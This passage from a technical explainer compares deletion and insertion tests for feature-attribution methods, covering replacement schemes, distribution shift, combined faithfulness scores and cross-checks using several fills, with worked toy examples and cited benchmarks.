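The evaluator ranks the features once, chooses a replacement scheme and divides the ranking into equal groups, say 20. They erase the groups in order for deletion and restore them in the same order for insertion, recording the score at the start and after each group, then join the recorded points with straight lines. If a curve only falls or only rises, the area computed from 20 steps is within 1/40 of the curve's total change from the exact area, so finer steps rarely matter. The evaluator also computes both curves for random rankings, since neither area means much without a baseline.

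The original tests, published by Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018, used a different replacement for each curve. According to Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, deletion replaced the photograph's pixels with a constant colour, such as black or the average, while insertion started from a blurred copy. Blur was meant to avoid a shift that arises because the most important pixels often form a rounded patch, which can look like a balloon to a classifier when the background is plain grey. In deletion, blur would have caused the opposite problem, because if a network classifies blurred images well, its score might barely change when the pixels are lost. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still treat using a constant for deletion and blur for insertion as the standard.

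Each replacement makes sense on its own, but using different ones for deletion and insertion makes the two scores hard to compare. When an explanation does well on insertion and badly on deletion, the evaluator can't tell whether the gap comes from removing versus adding features or from the change in replacement. Using the same replacement for both curves is better for diagnosing distribution shift.

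### Insertion is a deletion curve read backwards

With one ranking and one replacement scheme, insertion is closely related to a third curve, deletion with the least important features first. Let g(K) be the model's score when only the features in K remain and the other features are erased. With n features in total:

- insertion after k steps gives g(top k);
- deletion, least important first, gives g(top k) after n − k steps;
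- deletion, most important first, gives g(bottom n − k) after k steps.

Deleting words from least to most important produces the same inputs, in reverse order, as inserting them from most to least important. In a nine-word review, erasing the seven least important words leaves the same text as restoring the two most important to a blank. The areas under the two score curves are therefore equal, and an evaluator who has already run deletion in both orders learns nothing from adding insertion.

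After k steps of deletion, the model has every feature except the top k, and after k steps of insertion, it has only those k. Deletion therefore measures comprehensiveness at every amount of erasure, and insertion measures sufficiency. Both curves cover every level of damage, so the useful comparison is between removing the top features and removing the same number of bottom features.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) drops the redundant curve for this reason. READ is an attribution method for a family of video classifiers. Its evaluation restores or erases the highest-ranked parts of a clip at 14 shares, from 1/16 to 14/16. The reported score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, where the most important parts are deleted first. In the main test, the clip's mean value replaces the missing parts.

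A random ranking should score zero on that difference, but the random control in their tests scores between −0.018 and −0.032. The choice of shares to insert and delete probably explains this. For a random ranking, the expected score depends only on how much of the clip is visible. Insertion covers visible shares from 1/16 to 14/16, and deletion covers 15/16 down to 2/16. Thirteen shares appear in both and cancel, which leaves one fourteenth of the difference between the scores at 1/16 and 15/16 visible. A result of −0.03 would mean that the score at 1/16 is about 0.42 lower than at 15/16, which is plausible for a video classifier. Also inserting and deleting 15/16 of the clip would make the expected difference zero.

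### Disagreement with no shift at all

It is tempting to take disagreement between the curves as a sign of shift. Two small models show why this is a mistake.

Suppose a model receives readings from two sensors, each 1 or 0, and its training data contains many examples of all four combinations. Erasing a sensor sets its reading to 0. The shift component is zero because 0 is an ordinary reading and we take "no detection" as the reference for a missing sensor. An AND model outputs 1 only if both sensors read 1, and an OR model outputs 1 if at least one does. Both sensors read 1 in the test input. The first two features matter equally in every model below, so no ranking is better than another.

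| Model | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two inputs | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 |
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Average, but the score collapses to 0 if anything is erased | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

When the model computes AND, the score falls at the first deletion but rises only at the last insertion, so the explanation looks excellent under deletion and poor under insertion. OR gives the reverse, because either input alone is enough to keep the score high. For example, if a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", masking one word may change the score little, while restoring one after both are masked may bring back most of it.

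Distribution shift strongly affects the model in the last row. It averages the two features on natural inputs but fails when any part of the input is erased. Its deletion and insertion curves are identical to those of the AND model, so no analysis of the two curves can distinguish a model that needs both features from one that fails because of the erasure itself.

Interaction between inputs can also make deletion and insertion order two explanations differently. On the toy model f₄, where a pair of inputs counts only if both are present, the first explanation ranks the heavy pair above the light pair. The second ranks one input from the heavy pair first, then one from the light pair, then the remaining heavy input and the remaining light one. The second explanation does better on deletion, where a lower area is better, with 0.200 against 0.275. The first does better on insertion, where a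 higher area is better, with 0.475 against 0.300. This happens because removing one input from each pair lowers the model's output fastest, while completing the heavy pair first raises it fastest.

### When the curves must agree

A model is additive when its output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature. If C is the total contribution of the top k features relative to their replacements, deleting those features gives a score of f(x) − C, and inserting them into the fully erased input gives f(blank) + C, where f(blank) is the score on that erased input. The two scores always sum to f(x) + f(blank), so the deletion and insertion curves mirror each other.

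Hama and colleagues prove the corresponding result for areas, which is that the two areas are equal for an additive model. Both of their curves start from the same point and differ only in the order of changes, but by the identity above this is the same comparison. Each area measures how far a curve departs, in the desired direction, from a straight line between the end scores.

Interactions break the symmetry. For a pair of features, Hama and colleagues define the interaction as the score with both changed, minus the two scores with one changed, plus the score with neither changed. This is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for AND and 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for OR. An interaction affects a curve only once the last feature in the group has changed, so it arrives late under most orderings. For random orderings of n features the expected area above the straight line is

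(n + 1)/2 × Σ (1 − |u|)/(|u| + 1) × Δᵤ,

where the sum runs over all groups u of one or more features, |u| is the size of the group and Δᵤ its interaction. Single features contribute nothing. For the AND model the formula gives −1/2, and for OR +1/2. Hama and colleagues add up scores without dividing by the number of steps, so these figures correspond to −0.25 and +0.25 on the scale of the table.

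An exact attribution can score worse than another ranking for the same reason. Hama and colleagues construct a three-feature model with separate effects of 3, 2 and 1 and a negative interaction between the first two. With the interaction at −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, but swapping the second and third features in the ranking raises the area from 11 to 11.5. In logistic regression, however, and in any other model that applies an increasing function to an additive sum, ranking by Shapley value always gives the best area.

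The additive result suggests a quick test, which is to add the deletion and insertion scores at each step and subtract f(x) + f(blank). An additive response would give a result near zero throughout. A negative result resembles AND, and a positive one resembles OR. But the model's reaction to masks is also part of the function, so the test counts a collapse at the first mask as an interaction like any other.

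The test cannot detect shift when its effects are additive. Suppose a classifier scores a four-word text at 0.90, and masking the words lowers the score by 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, regardless of which other words are masked. Deletion gives 0.90, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30. Insertion gives 0.30, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. The two scores sum to 1.20 at every step, so the curves agree perfectly, and both rank the first word far ahead. But the first word may be a rare name that the model splits into five tokens, and perhaps 0.02 of its 0.30 drop comes from lost information and 0.28 from the model's reaction to five masks in a row. Restoring the name also removes the five masks, so insertion overstates the name's importance by as much as deletion does.

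### The symmetric relevance gain

Since each curve can mislead in its own way, several evaluations combine them. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, start from two improvements over random removal. Let A(most) be the area for deletion with the most important features first, A(least) the area with the least important first, and A(random) the average area over random orders. A good explanation makes the first small and the second large, so the two gains are

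A(random) − A(most) and A(least) − A(random).

Their sum is the symmetric relevance gain:

[A(random) − A(most)] + [A(least) − A(random)] = A(least) − A(most).

The random baseline cancels, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate it. By the identity above, the result is also the insertion area minus the deletion area under a single replacement scheme, which is the score Trędowicz and colleagues report. Hama and colleagues prove that this score has an expected value of zero for a random ranking, even when the model has interactions.

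The formula also explains some disagreements between the curves. For scores between 0 and 1, deletion can beat the random baseline by at most A(random), and insertion by at most 1 − A(random). If a harsh replacement lowers A(random) to 0.10, explainers that beat the baseline can differ by at most 0.10 on deletion but by up to 0.90 on insertion. Blücher and colleagues observed this pattern on ImageNet photographs. Across test set-ups, as the random baseline rose, the spread between explainers grew when the most important features were deleted first (correlation 0.88) and shrank when the order was reversed (−0.92). One curve may therefore separate two explainers clearly while the other barely does, without the two results conflicting. The combined measure avoids these limits, and across 40 set-ups it ranked methods much more consistently than either area alone.

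Consistency is a different matter from freedom from shift. Each score equals f(x) minus an information component I and a shift component S, so the gain is an average over k of

[I(top k erased) − I(bottom k erased)] + [S(top k erased) − S(bottom k erased)].

This sum cancels shift that depends only on the number of erased features, but not shift that depends on which features are missing. In the 24-word review from the previous section, masking the explainer's four adjacent words lowered the score by 0.06 through lost information and 0.30 through shift. Suppose the four lowest-ranked words are scattered, and masking them lowers the score by 0.02 through lost information and 0.06 through shift. At this point on the curves the gain is 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.28, and 0.24 of that is shift.

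In READ, a ranking can beat the random control without explaining anything about the model. One control ranks patches by closeness to the centre of the frame and never uses the model. On Something-Something V2, a set of clips of people handling objects, it scored 0.101 in the test that ranks patches within each frame, compared with −0.031 for the random control and 0.205 for Integrated Gradients. Its gain over the random control was therefore more than half that of Integrated Gradients. Some of this gain surely comes from information in the central patches, because Trędowicz and colleagues note that the objects tend to be near the centre. But the central patches also form one compact region, while random patches are scattered, and we can't tell from the scores how much each difference contributes.

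The symmetric gain also equals the reversed-ranking gap of Eiras-Franco and colleagues when both use the same score and replacement, because reversing the ranking turns one deletion order into the other. On f₄, the symmetric gain therefore also ranks the explanation that keeps pairs together higher. When the deletion and insertion curves disagree, combining them averages the two results, which may not suit the evaluator's question.

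### A benchmark where insertion changes the order

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports a disagreement of this kind in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The paper compares four attribution methods. The first pools gradients over a layer of the network, the second combines gradients and activations position by position, and the third masks the squares of a grid and records how far the score falls. The fourth is the paper's own method, which combines the second and third.

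The score is the model's average probability for the target class over the pixels of the target object. For deletion, they replaced the top-ranked 20% of the object's pixels with a mean value. For insertion, they restored just those pixels to an image that was otherwise entirely the mean value. The grid method did best on deletion. On insertion it came last and the pooled-gradient method came first:

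| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Position-by-position gradients | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Mixture | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| Grid masking | 0.097 | 0.031 |

SBD and Pascal VOC are collections of labelled photographs. The gains vary a lot between runs. For pooled gradients on SBD, the standard deviation is 0.196, so that method's lead over the other gradient method on SBD is uncertain.

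Sakib and colleagues suggest that insertion favours broader maps. Every method restores the same 20% of pixels, so "broader" may mean that the pixels are spread more widely over the object. Scattered pixels could show a network the outline of a whole animal where a few solid blocks show only a leg. The grid method also has an advantage on deletion, because it selects regions by masking them in an otherwise natural image and measuring the fall in the same score that the deletion test uses. If masking a region causes a large fall through distribution shift, the method will rank that region highly and do better on the deletion test as a result.

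Deletion here leaves the rest of the object and all of its surroundings visible, while insertion removes both. A model that recognises a boat partly by the water around it therefore loses that cue only in the insertion test. These results can't show which explanation is right, and the paper sensibly treats insertion as a complementary diagnostic instead of ranking methods by it.

### Optimising the areas directly

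If the areas measured faithfulness, the best explanation would be the ranking that optimises them. To find such a ranking, Møller and colleagues leave the evaluated model unchanged and train a second network that takes an input and outputs an attribution. At each training step they draw a number k at random, keep the top k features, mask the rest, and reward the second network for keeping the model's output close to its original value. Averaged over k, this reward is the insertion area. Selecting exactly the top k features gives no gradient to learn from, so they add random noise to the attributions, which turns the selection into a random draw of k features, and use a smooth approximation of that draw.

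They report that the resulting method, Ra-NEM, scores higher on faithfulness than the methods they compared it with and does well on other measures of explanation quality. It is also fast, because it doesn't need a new search for each input.

Training an explainer on these areas makes a high area weaker evidence of why the model made its prediction, because training finds whatever ranking keeps the score high on partly masked inputs. If the model reports a balloon when given an oval of pixels on a blank background, the second network should learn to select ovals in photographs of balloons. Edin and colleagues' search for the highest possible AOPC has the same weakness. An explainer trained on these areas needs to be evaluated with a replacement not used in its training.

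### Drawing conclusions from the pair

When an explanation clearly beats random rankings on both curves, its top features affect the score more than its bottom ones under this replacement, whether the other features are present or missing. Shift that depends only on the amount erased can't produce that result. Shift tied to particular features still can, as the four-word text showed, so agreement between the curves should raise confidence in the explanation only modestly unless the random rankings also match it in shape and word class.

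Insertion is most informative when the model has many classes. If restoring 10% of the pixels raises the probability of "albatross" from near zero to 0.8 in a network with 1,000 classes, general damage to the image is an unlikely cause, because it would not be expected to favour that class over the others. A sentiment classifier with only two classes, however, may label a heavily masked review correctly by default.

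Disagreement between the deletion and insertion curves doesn't establish distribution shift. The evaluator should first check that both curves used the same replacement and that neither was close to its limit. If deletion still falls early while insertion rises late, either the model needs several features together or it breaks down at the first gap. The evaluator can distinguish these explanations by filling the gap left by one top feature with natural but neutral content. A model that needs the missing feature will still lose most of its score, while a model that reacts badly to masks will recover much of it.

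## Repeating the test with other replacements

Filling a gap with natural content is one case of a broader check, in which the evaluator erases the same features several times, using a different replacement each time. If the score falls by a similar amount with every replacement, the drop is unlikely to come from one particular replacement scheme. If it falls only with mask tokens, the mask token is the most likely cause.

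### Running the comparison

The schemes need to differ in their side effects, because two schemes with the same side effect will tend to agree whether or not the explanation is right. Most schemes belong to one of four families:

| Family | In a text | In an image | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fill | Insert a mask token | Paint in the average colour | The model treats the constant as content |
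| Sampled fill | Insert words from other texts | Paste in patches of other photographs | The fill contradicts what is left |
| Generative fill | Insert words that a language model proposes | Inpaint with an image generator | The fill restores the erased evidence |
| Dropping | Delete the words and close the gap | Leave the patches out | The remaining parts combine in a new way |

Dropping isn't always possible for images. A vision transformer processes each patch as a separate token, so it can run on whatever patches remain, but a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a complete grid of pixels.

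The evaluator computes each explainer's attributions once and erases the same features from the same inputs under every replacement scheme. Sampled and generative fills vary, so the evaluator averages the model's scores over several draws per input. Each scheme also needs its own random-removal baseline, since random erasure lowers the score far more under some schemes than under others.

In the film review, masking "superb" lowered the score by 0.50. Replacing it with the language model's five suggestions gave a mean score of 0.70, a drop of 0.20, and replacing it with words from the marginal reference gave 0.60, a drop of 0.30. Suppose the evaluator also deletes the word, and "The acting is and the plot moves quickly" scores 0.66, a drop of 0.24. The drop is between 0.20 and 0.30 with all three of these quite different methods, so the word matters, but about half of the 0.50 drop comes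 from the mask token.

Averaged fills give the information component directly if they are a fair sample from the chosen reference.

For rankings, the usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of explainers and d is the difference between an explainer's ranks under the two schemes. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose five explainers have these average drops in excess of random removal:

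| Explainer | Mask token | Unknown-word token | Language-model fill | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The two constant tokens are the only replacements that rank A first, and they give the same order, so ρ = 1. Switching from the mask token to the language-model fill moves A from rank 1 to rank 4, C from 3 to 1, and D from 4 to 3. The squared differences are 9, 4 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Language-model fills and dropping differ only in the order of B and C, so ρ = 0.9.

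With so few explainers, ρ is a coarse measure. Two random rankings of five explainers have a ρ of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and two random rankings of three agree perfectly one time in six. A single explainer that does badly under every replacement also inflates ρ. E ranks last under all of them, and without it the correlation between the mask token and the language-model fill falls from 0.3 to −0.4. It also helps to split the inputs in half and correlate one scheme's rankings on the two halves, because two schemes can't be expected to agree with each other more closely than each agrees with itself.

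### How much rankings vary in practice

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) noted that different evaluation strategies rank attribution methods in conflicting orders. Blücher and colleagues made the most thorough count of such conflicts by repeating deletion tests on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They varied the fill, the number of patches in each image (25, 100, 500 or 5,000), and the network.

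The five fills were the dataset's average colour, patches from random training images, a single colour sampled from the image itself, a classical inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, and inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Both networks were ResNet-50s, one trained the standard way and the other with a newer recipe that alters the training images much more heavily. Five fills, four patch counts and two networks make 40 set-ups, which the paper calls occlusion strategies.

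Each of the 40 set-ups ranked five attribution methods and a random control. Deleting the most important features first produced 17 different rankings, and deleting the least important first produced 23. The symmetric relevance gain, which combines the two orders, produced 7. An evaluator who wanted a particular method to win could often find a set-up that favoured it. In one example with the most important features deleted first, training-set patches ranked Integrated Gradients first, LRP second and saliency (the size of the score's gradient at each pixel) last. Diffusion fills ranked LRP first, saliency second and Integrated Gradients last. The correlation between these two rankings was −0.5.

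These counts come from the January 2024 preprint. The abstract of the version Blücher and colleagues later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also gives 40 strategies. One formula in the preprint labels the most-important-first area "higher better" and the least-important-first area "lower better", but these labels should be swapped according to the paper's own definitions and first diagram.

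Some of this disagreement has causes other than the replacements. Half of the set-ups use a different network, and an explainer can be more faithful to one network than to another. But the choice of network was only weakly related to how typical a ranking was, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.22 for the two deletion orders, against a typical chance fluctuation of 0.16. Sampling noise may also have created some of the 17 and 23, because methods with close scores can swap places on 100 images.

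The reduction from 17 and 23 rankings to 7 may be enough for choosing an explainer, since the remaining disagreement was between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied far less across the set-ups under the symmetric gain, with a variance of 0.0005 against 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the gain's two halves. For diagnosing a score drop, however, that stability is a drawback, because the evaluator wants to know whether the drop depends on the replacement, and a measure that barely responds to the replacement can't show this. The report should therefore keep the sizes of the drops and the two one-sided rankings.

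### What the R-OMS score measures

Blücher and colleagues also propose a way to identify trustworthy set-ups. They erase random patches in growing amounts and record the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. They then average over the whole curve to get the area under the random deletion curve, A(random), which they call the R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope") score. They take a high score as a sign that the replacement is reliable for this model.

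The score picks up differences that a person looking at the images would miss. Grey patches look equally artificial to us whichever network receives them, but the heavily augmented ResNet-50 kept classifying images confidently after large parts had been greyed out, while the standard one did not. Blücher and colleagues think it learned during training to ignore uninformative patches. Training-set patches, which are pieces of real photographs, scored badly because they don't match the rest of the picture. Diffusion fills scored highest. The fill affected the score more than any other choice they varied.

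They then measured how close each set-up's ranking came to the most common ranking, giving more weight to the top places, and correlated this closeness with several properties of the set-up:

| Property of the set-up | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| R-OMS score | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Number of patches | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Type of fill, in its best ordering | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Model's highest probability for any class | 0.59 | 0.11 |

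When the most important features are deleted first, R-OMS is easily the best predictor. In the reverse order, it predicts less well than the number of patches, and the rankings seemed most consistent at middling scores. When R-OMS was low, the random control beat established explainers in both orders, which is good reason to think that something other than lost evidence caused those drops.

A ranking close to the most common one can still be wrong, because a bias shared by most set-ups would also affect the most common ranking. Part of the 0.79 may also have a simpler cause than distribution shift. When A(random) is low, the explainers' deletion scores are close together, so small fluctuations change their order.

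The larger problem is that a high R-OMS score doesn't mean a small shift component. For a fixed reference R and shift component S, the score on an erased input is R − S, so the R-OMS score is the average of R minus the average of S. Suppose the average of R is 0.60 under a marginal reference. A grey fill that gives 0.50 has a shift component of 0.10, and an inpainting that gives 0.85 has one of −0.25, perhaps because the generator keeps redrawing the dog that the evaluator erased. The inpainting gets the higher R-OMS score, although grey is closer to the reference. A replacement that copied the original pixels back would get the best typical score while erasing nothing.

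The score is also lower for some models than others for reasons unrelated to shift. A network that needs most of an image loses confidence quickly under any method that really removes information, while one that can recognise a dog from an ear does not. The default class can also distort the score. R-OMS would probably rate masking as highly reliable for the RoBERTa toxicity classifier, which rarely changed its prediction however many words Crothers and colleagues masked. R-OMS works best for comparing schemes on one model, alongside some evidence that the scheme really removes what it covers.

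### Why agreement between unlike replacements counts for more

A model can treat a constant fill as a meaningful object. According to Blücher and colleagues, Jain and colleagues (2022) called this missingness bias. Patches meant to represent missing content raise the probability of specific classes, such as a checkerboard. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show the same effect with random masks. Deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changed the predictions of a ResNet and a vision transformer, even though most of the image content was still visible. In their other examples, the new labels include "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain". The evaluator can look for this bias by listing which classes gain probability after erasure. If the model keeps labeling unrelated photographs as jigsaw puzzles, the fill is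 responsible.

Suppose replacing a word with a mask token causes a large score drop, and the evaluator next tries the unknown-word token. If lost information caused the drop, the second token might reproduce it 90% of the time. If shift caused it, the second token might still reproduce it perhaps 80% of the time, because the model handles that token no better. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Deleting the word inserts no unfamiliar token, so it might reproduce the drop in 80% of information cases but only 20% of shift cases, a ratio of 4. These percentages are invented, but a second replacement scheme should be less informative whenever it shares a side effect with the first.

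Cohen and colleagues found that similar replacements ranked the same attribution method first, while a different kind of replacement did not. On the three convolutional networks they tested, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first under deletion, blur and average colour. Their own test uses a generator to repaint the top-ranked patches as the model's second-choice class, and counts a success only if the prediction changes to that class. Under this test, either Grad-CAM or FullGrad, two other gradient-based methods, ranked first. They suggest that SmoothGrad's attributions are scattered over the whole image, so erasing them causes an unusually large shift.

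That is plausible, and the earlier contiguity example shows how it could happen. But the new test may have the opposite bias. Cohen and colleagues say the generator has trouble with scattered single pixels, so they coarsen every attribution into patches. Even then, a compact region is easier to repaint convincingly than scattered patches. The researchers also changed the definition of success when they changed the fill, so the fill alone may not explain the new ranking. In a user study, the new ranking matched human preferences better, but that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

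The most useful agreement reported so far is between diffusion fills and token dropping. Blücher and colleagues compared several fills with dropping on a vision transformer, erasing patches at random. Diffusion fills and dropping gave closely matching R-OMS scores, and the transformer's internal representations of the remaining patches were also similar. They found this very unexpected, since diffusion fills complete the picture while dropping leaves the model with only part of it.

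These two schemes share almost no side effects. Dropping can't redraw the erased object or add a new one, and diffusion doesn't leave the transformer with fewer tokens than usual. If diffusion had regularly restored the missing evidence, its scores should have stayed above those for dropping. The matching scores therefore suggest that both schemes come close to simply removing the evidence, at least on average. However, this result comes from one model and random erasure, while an explainer may select a whole object. A generator can usually reconstruct scattered missing patches, but if a whole dog is erased, it has to generate new content in its place.

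### When schemes disagree without any shift

Marginal and conditional fills can give very different drops because they measure different things. In the toy model that reads only x₁, marginal fills gave a drop of 1/2 and conditional fills gave none, because the conditional fill copied x₁ from its duplicate, x₂. Under the marginal reference, that difference of 1/2 isn't a shift component.

The evaluator can test for this kind of redundancy by also erasing the suspected duplicate. Conditional fills then can't copy the value from the other input, so they draw (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. The mean output is 1/2, and the drop rises from zero to 1/2, the same drop as with marginal fills. In a photograph of a horse, inpainting may restore an erased head from the visible body and leave the score almost unchanged. If the drop stays small after the evaluator erases the body too, the prediction probably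 didn't depend much on the head. If the drop rises sharply, either the first fill was restoring the head or the body mattered by itself, and erasing the body alone helps to tell which.

A fill can also add evidence for another class. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog, and would give 0.80 if one patch were absent. The evaluator replaces that patch with one from another photograph, and the new patch happens to contain a duck. The probability of "dog" falls to 0.40, while "duck" rises to 0.50. The drop for "dog" is 0.50, but only 0.10 of it comes from losing the original patch.

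Averaging over many fills only partly solves this problem. With four fills that add a duck, a car, a tree and a cup, each added class has an average probability of about 0.13, so "dog" is clearly the top class again. But "dog" scored 0.40 with every fill, so its average is still 0.40 and the drop is still 0.50. The probabilities of all classes must sum to one, so any added class takes probability away from the original class. One remedy is to compare the original class with a class that none of the fills resembles. If the model rates "dog" 40 times as likely as "wolf" both with and without the duck, the pasted patch has added a competing class without changing the evidence for "dog" over "wolf".

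Cohen and colleagues add such evidence on purpose by asking the generator for the runner-up class. They stop at half the image because beyond that point the generator often succeeds simply by adding another object. It could also do this with 30% of the image, and the explainer would then get credit for finding evidence when the generator had only added a second animal.

A similar problem can occur in text without any fill. If an explainer marks "not" in "The acting is not superb", deleting that word leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The negative score collapses, partly because the model has lost evidence and partly because the remaining words now read as praise. A mask token leaves a visible gap where "not" might have been. A large score drop after deletion and a small one after masking would therefore not be evidence that the mask hid a distribution shift.

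### Explainers that share the test's replacement

Some explainers work by masking features themselves, and they do best when the test fills in masked features the same way. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with several fills and tested them with the classical inpainting algorithm. Shapley values based on that algorithm had a symmetric gain of 0.47, those based on the average colour had 0.40, and LRP, which doesn't mask anything, had 0.35. More than half of the lead over LRP therefore disappears when the explainer and the test use different fills. Blücher and colleagues are reasonably reassured that the mismatched version still beats LRP. But a ranking may change between two schemes only because one of the explainers no longer shares its fill with the test.

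The newest large comparison may contain a subtler version of this effect. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose a replacement called adversarial information masking. They first build an adversarial copy of the input by making small changes, step by step, that each increase the model's error. Then they replace the selected features with the corresponding values from that copy. They compared this with zeros and with interpolation from neighbouring features, on images, audio and electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity. The explainer that came out as most faithful depended heavily on the replacement:

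| Task | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio, waveform | Gradient, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute |
| Audio, spectrogram | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | SmoothGrad, squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, over time | SmoothGrad, squared | Gradient × input, absolute | Integrated Gradients |
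| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

Results with zeros and interpolation agree on four of the six tasks, while results with adversarial values agree with neither on any task. On audio spectrograms, the two methods that do best under interpolation and zeros are among the worst under adversarial values.

A first-order approximation explains much of this pattern. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to feature i, or how fast the score changes as the feature changes. Setting xᵢ to zero lowers the score by roughly xᵢgᵢ. Gradient × input computes this product, and Integrated Gradients computes a refined version of it, usually with zero as its starting point. An adversarial change instead moves each feature by up to a small amount ε in whichever direction hurts the model most, which lowers the score by roughly ε|gᵢ|. The absolute gradient best predicts this drop.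 Across the five audio and EEG tasks, a form of Integrated Gradients came out best on three when the replacements were zeros. With adversarial values, a plain or smoothed gradient came out best on all five, in absolute or squared form on four of them. The approximation is rough for large changes, but it suggests that an explainer's result in each test depends partly on how well it predicts the effect of that particular replacement.

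Hsieh and colleagues argue that adversarial replacement values are less biased, partly because random attributions score closer to zero with them when the evaluator subtracts the most-important-first curve from the least-important-first one. But the expected difference for a random ranking is zero under any replacement, however badly it disturbs the model, so a nonzero difference reflects sampling noise. Their measure also divides by the accuracy lost when every feature is replaced, which magnifies this noise for any replacement that leaves accuracy high. The adversarial copy has a large denominator by design, because they tuned it so that replacing every feature lowered accuracy to about chance.

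Hsieh and colleagues also argue from consistency. In 30 of 48 configurations, rankings from the two deletion orders matched most closely with adversarial values, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. This compares deletion orders within one replacement and does not measure whether replacements agree with each other. Hsieh and colleagues warn that high consistency doesn't guarantee an unbiased test, and note that they tested no language models and no synthetic data with known relevant features.

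Adversarial values are chosen with full knowledge of the network to provide evidence against the right answer, so they don't model a feature's absence. A score drop under them shows that the model is sensitive to the selected features, but it is little evidence of what would happen if those features were merely unknown. The study is good evidence that the choice of replacement still determines which explainer ranks first in 2026, but much weaker evidence about which replacement to trust.

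### Choosing the schemes in advance

With so many defensible settings to choose from, an evaluator can cheat, or mislead themselves. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats exploiting this choice as an attack on the evaluation. It finds that seemingly innocent changes to the settings can alter the outcome considerably, across several datasets, models and explainers, and proposes ranking explainers across many settings instead of one.

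A plain average across replacements gives the most weight to the family with the most members. On the networks that Cohen and colleagues tested, it would count three results in favour of SmoothGrad (deletion, blur and average colour) against one from inpainting, although the first three are nearly the same test. It is better to average within each family before averaging across families, and to choose the families before looking at any results. At least one family should contain a replacement that none of the explainers uses internally.

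## Measuring the likelihood of the erased input

An inpainted photograph looks more natural than one with grey patches, and a generative model can help measure this difference. Generative models learn the distribution of their training data, and many can assign any input a likelihood, which is a probability for a text or a probability density for an image. An erased input that is far less likely than natural ones is probably off-distribution. However, an unfamiliar input can also have a high likelihood, as can happen with grey fills.

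### Scoring a text

The evaluator picks a generative model trained on the same kind of data as the evaluated model. They use it to compute the likelihoods of the original input, the erased input and several hundred held-out natural inputs, then find where the erased input's likelihood falls among those of the held-out inputs. Training inputs are unsuitable for this comparison because a generative model usually gives them slightly higher likelihoods than new data of the same kind.

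A language model that reads from left to right gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of the text is the sum of the logs of those probabilities. No term in the sum can be positive, so deleting a word removes a negative term. Here are invented values for the film review:

| Token | Original | "superb" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| acting | −5.0 | −5.0 |
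| is | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| superb | −6.0 | |
| and | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| the | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| plot | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| moves | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| quickly | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| **Total** | **−29.0** | **−27.5** |
| **Per token** | **−3.22** | **−3.44** |

The deletion makes "and" much harder to predict, which lowers the total log-probability by 4.5, but leaving out the deleted word's own term raises it by 6.0. The total therefore rises by 1.5, and the language model assigns the broken sentence about 4.5 times the probability of the original, only because it is shorter. This gain is largest for rare content words, which explainers tend to select. The average log-probability per token falls, as it should, and perplexity rises from 25 to 31.

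Averaging over a long text can hide the effect of a gap. In a 300-token review, an extra loss of 4.5 at one gap raises the average by only 0.015, so the loss on the few tokens after each gap is worth reporting separately. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity because their first tokens have little context, so the held-out texts should be of similar length. Even among natural reviews of similar length, perplexity varies a lot. If 640 of 1,000 held-out reviews have a perplexity below 31, the broken sentence, with a perplexity of 31, is at the 64th percentile, which is unremarkable.

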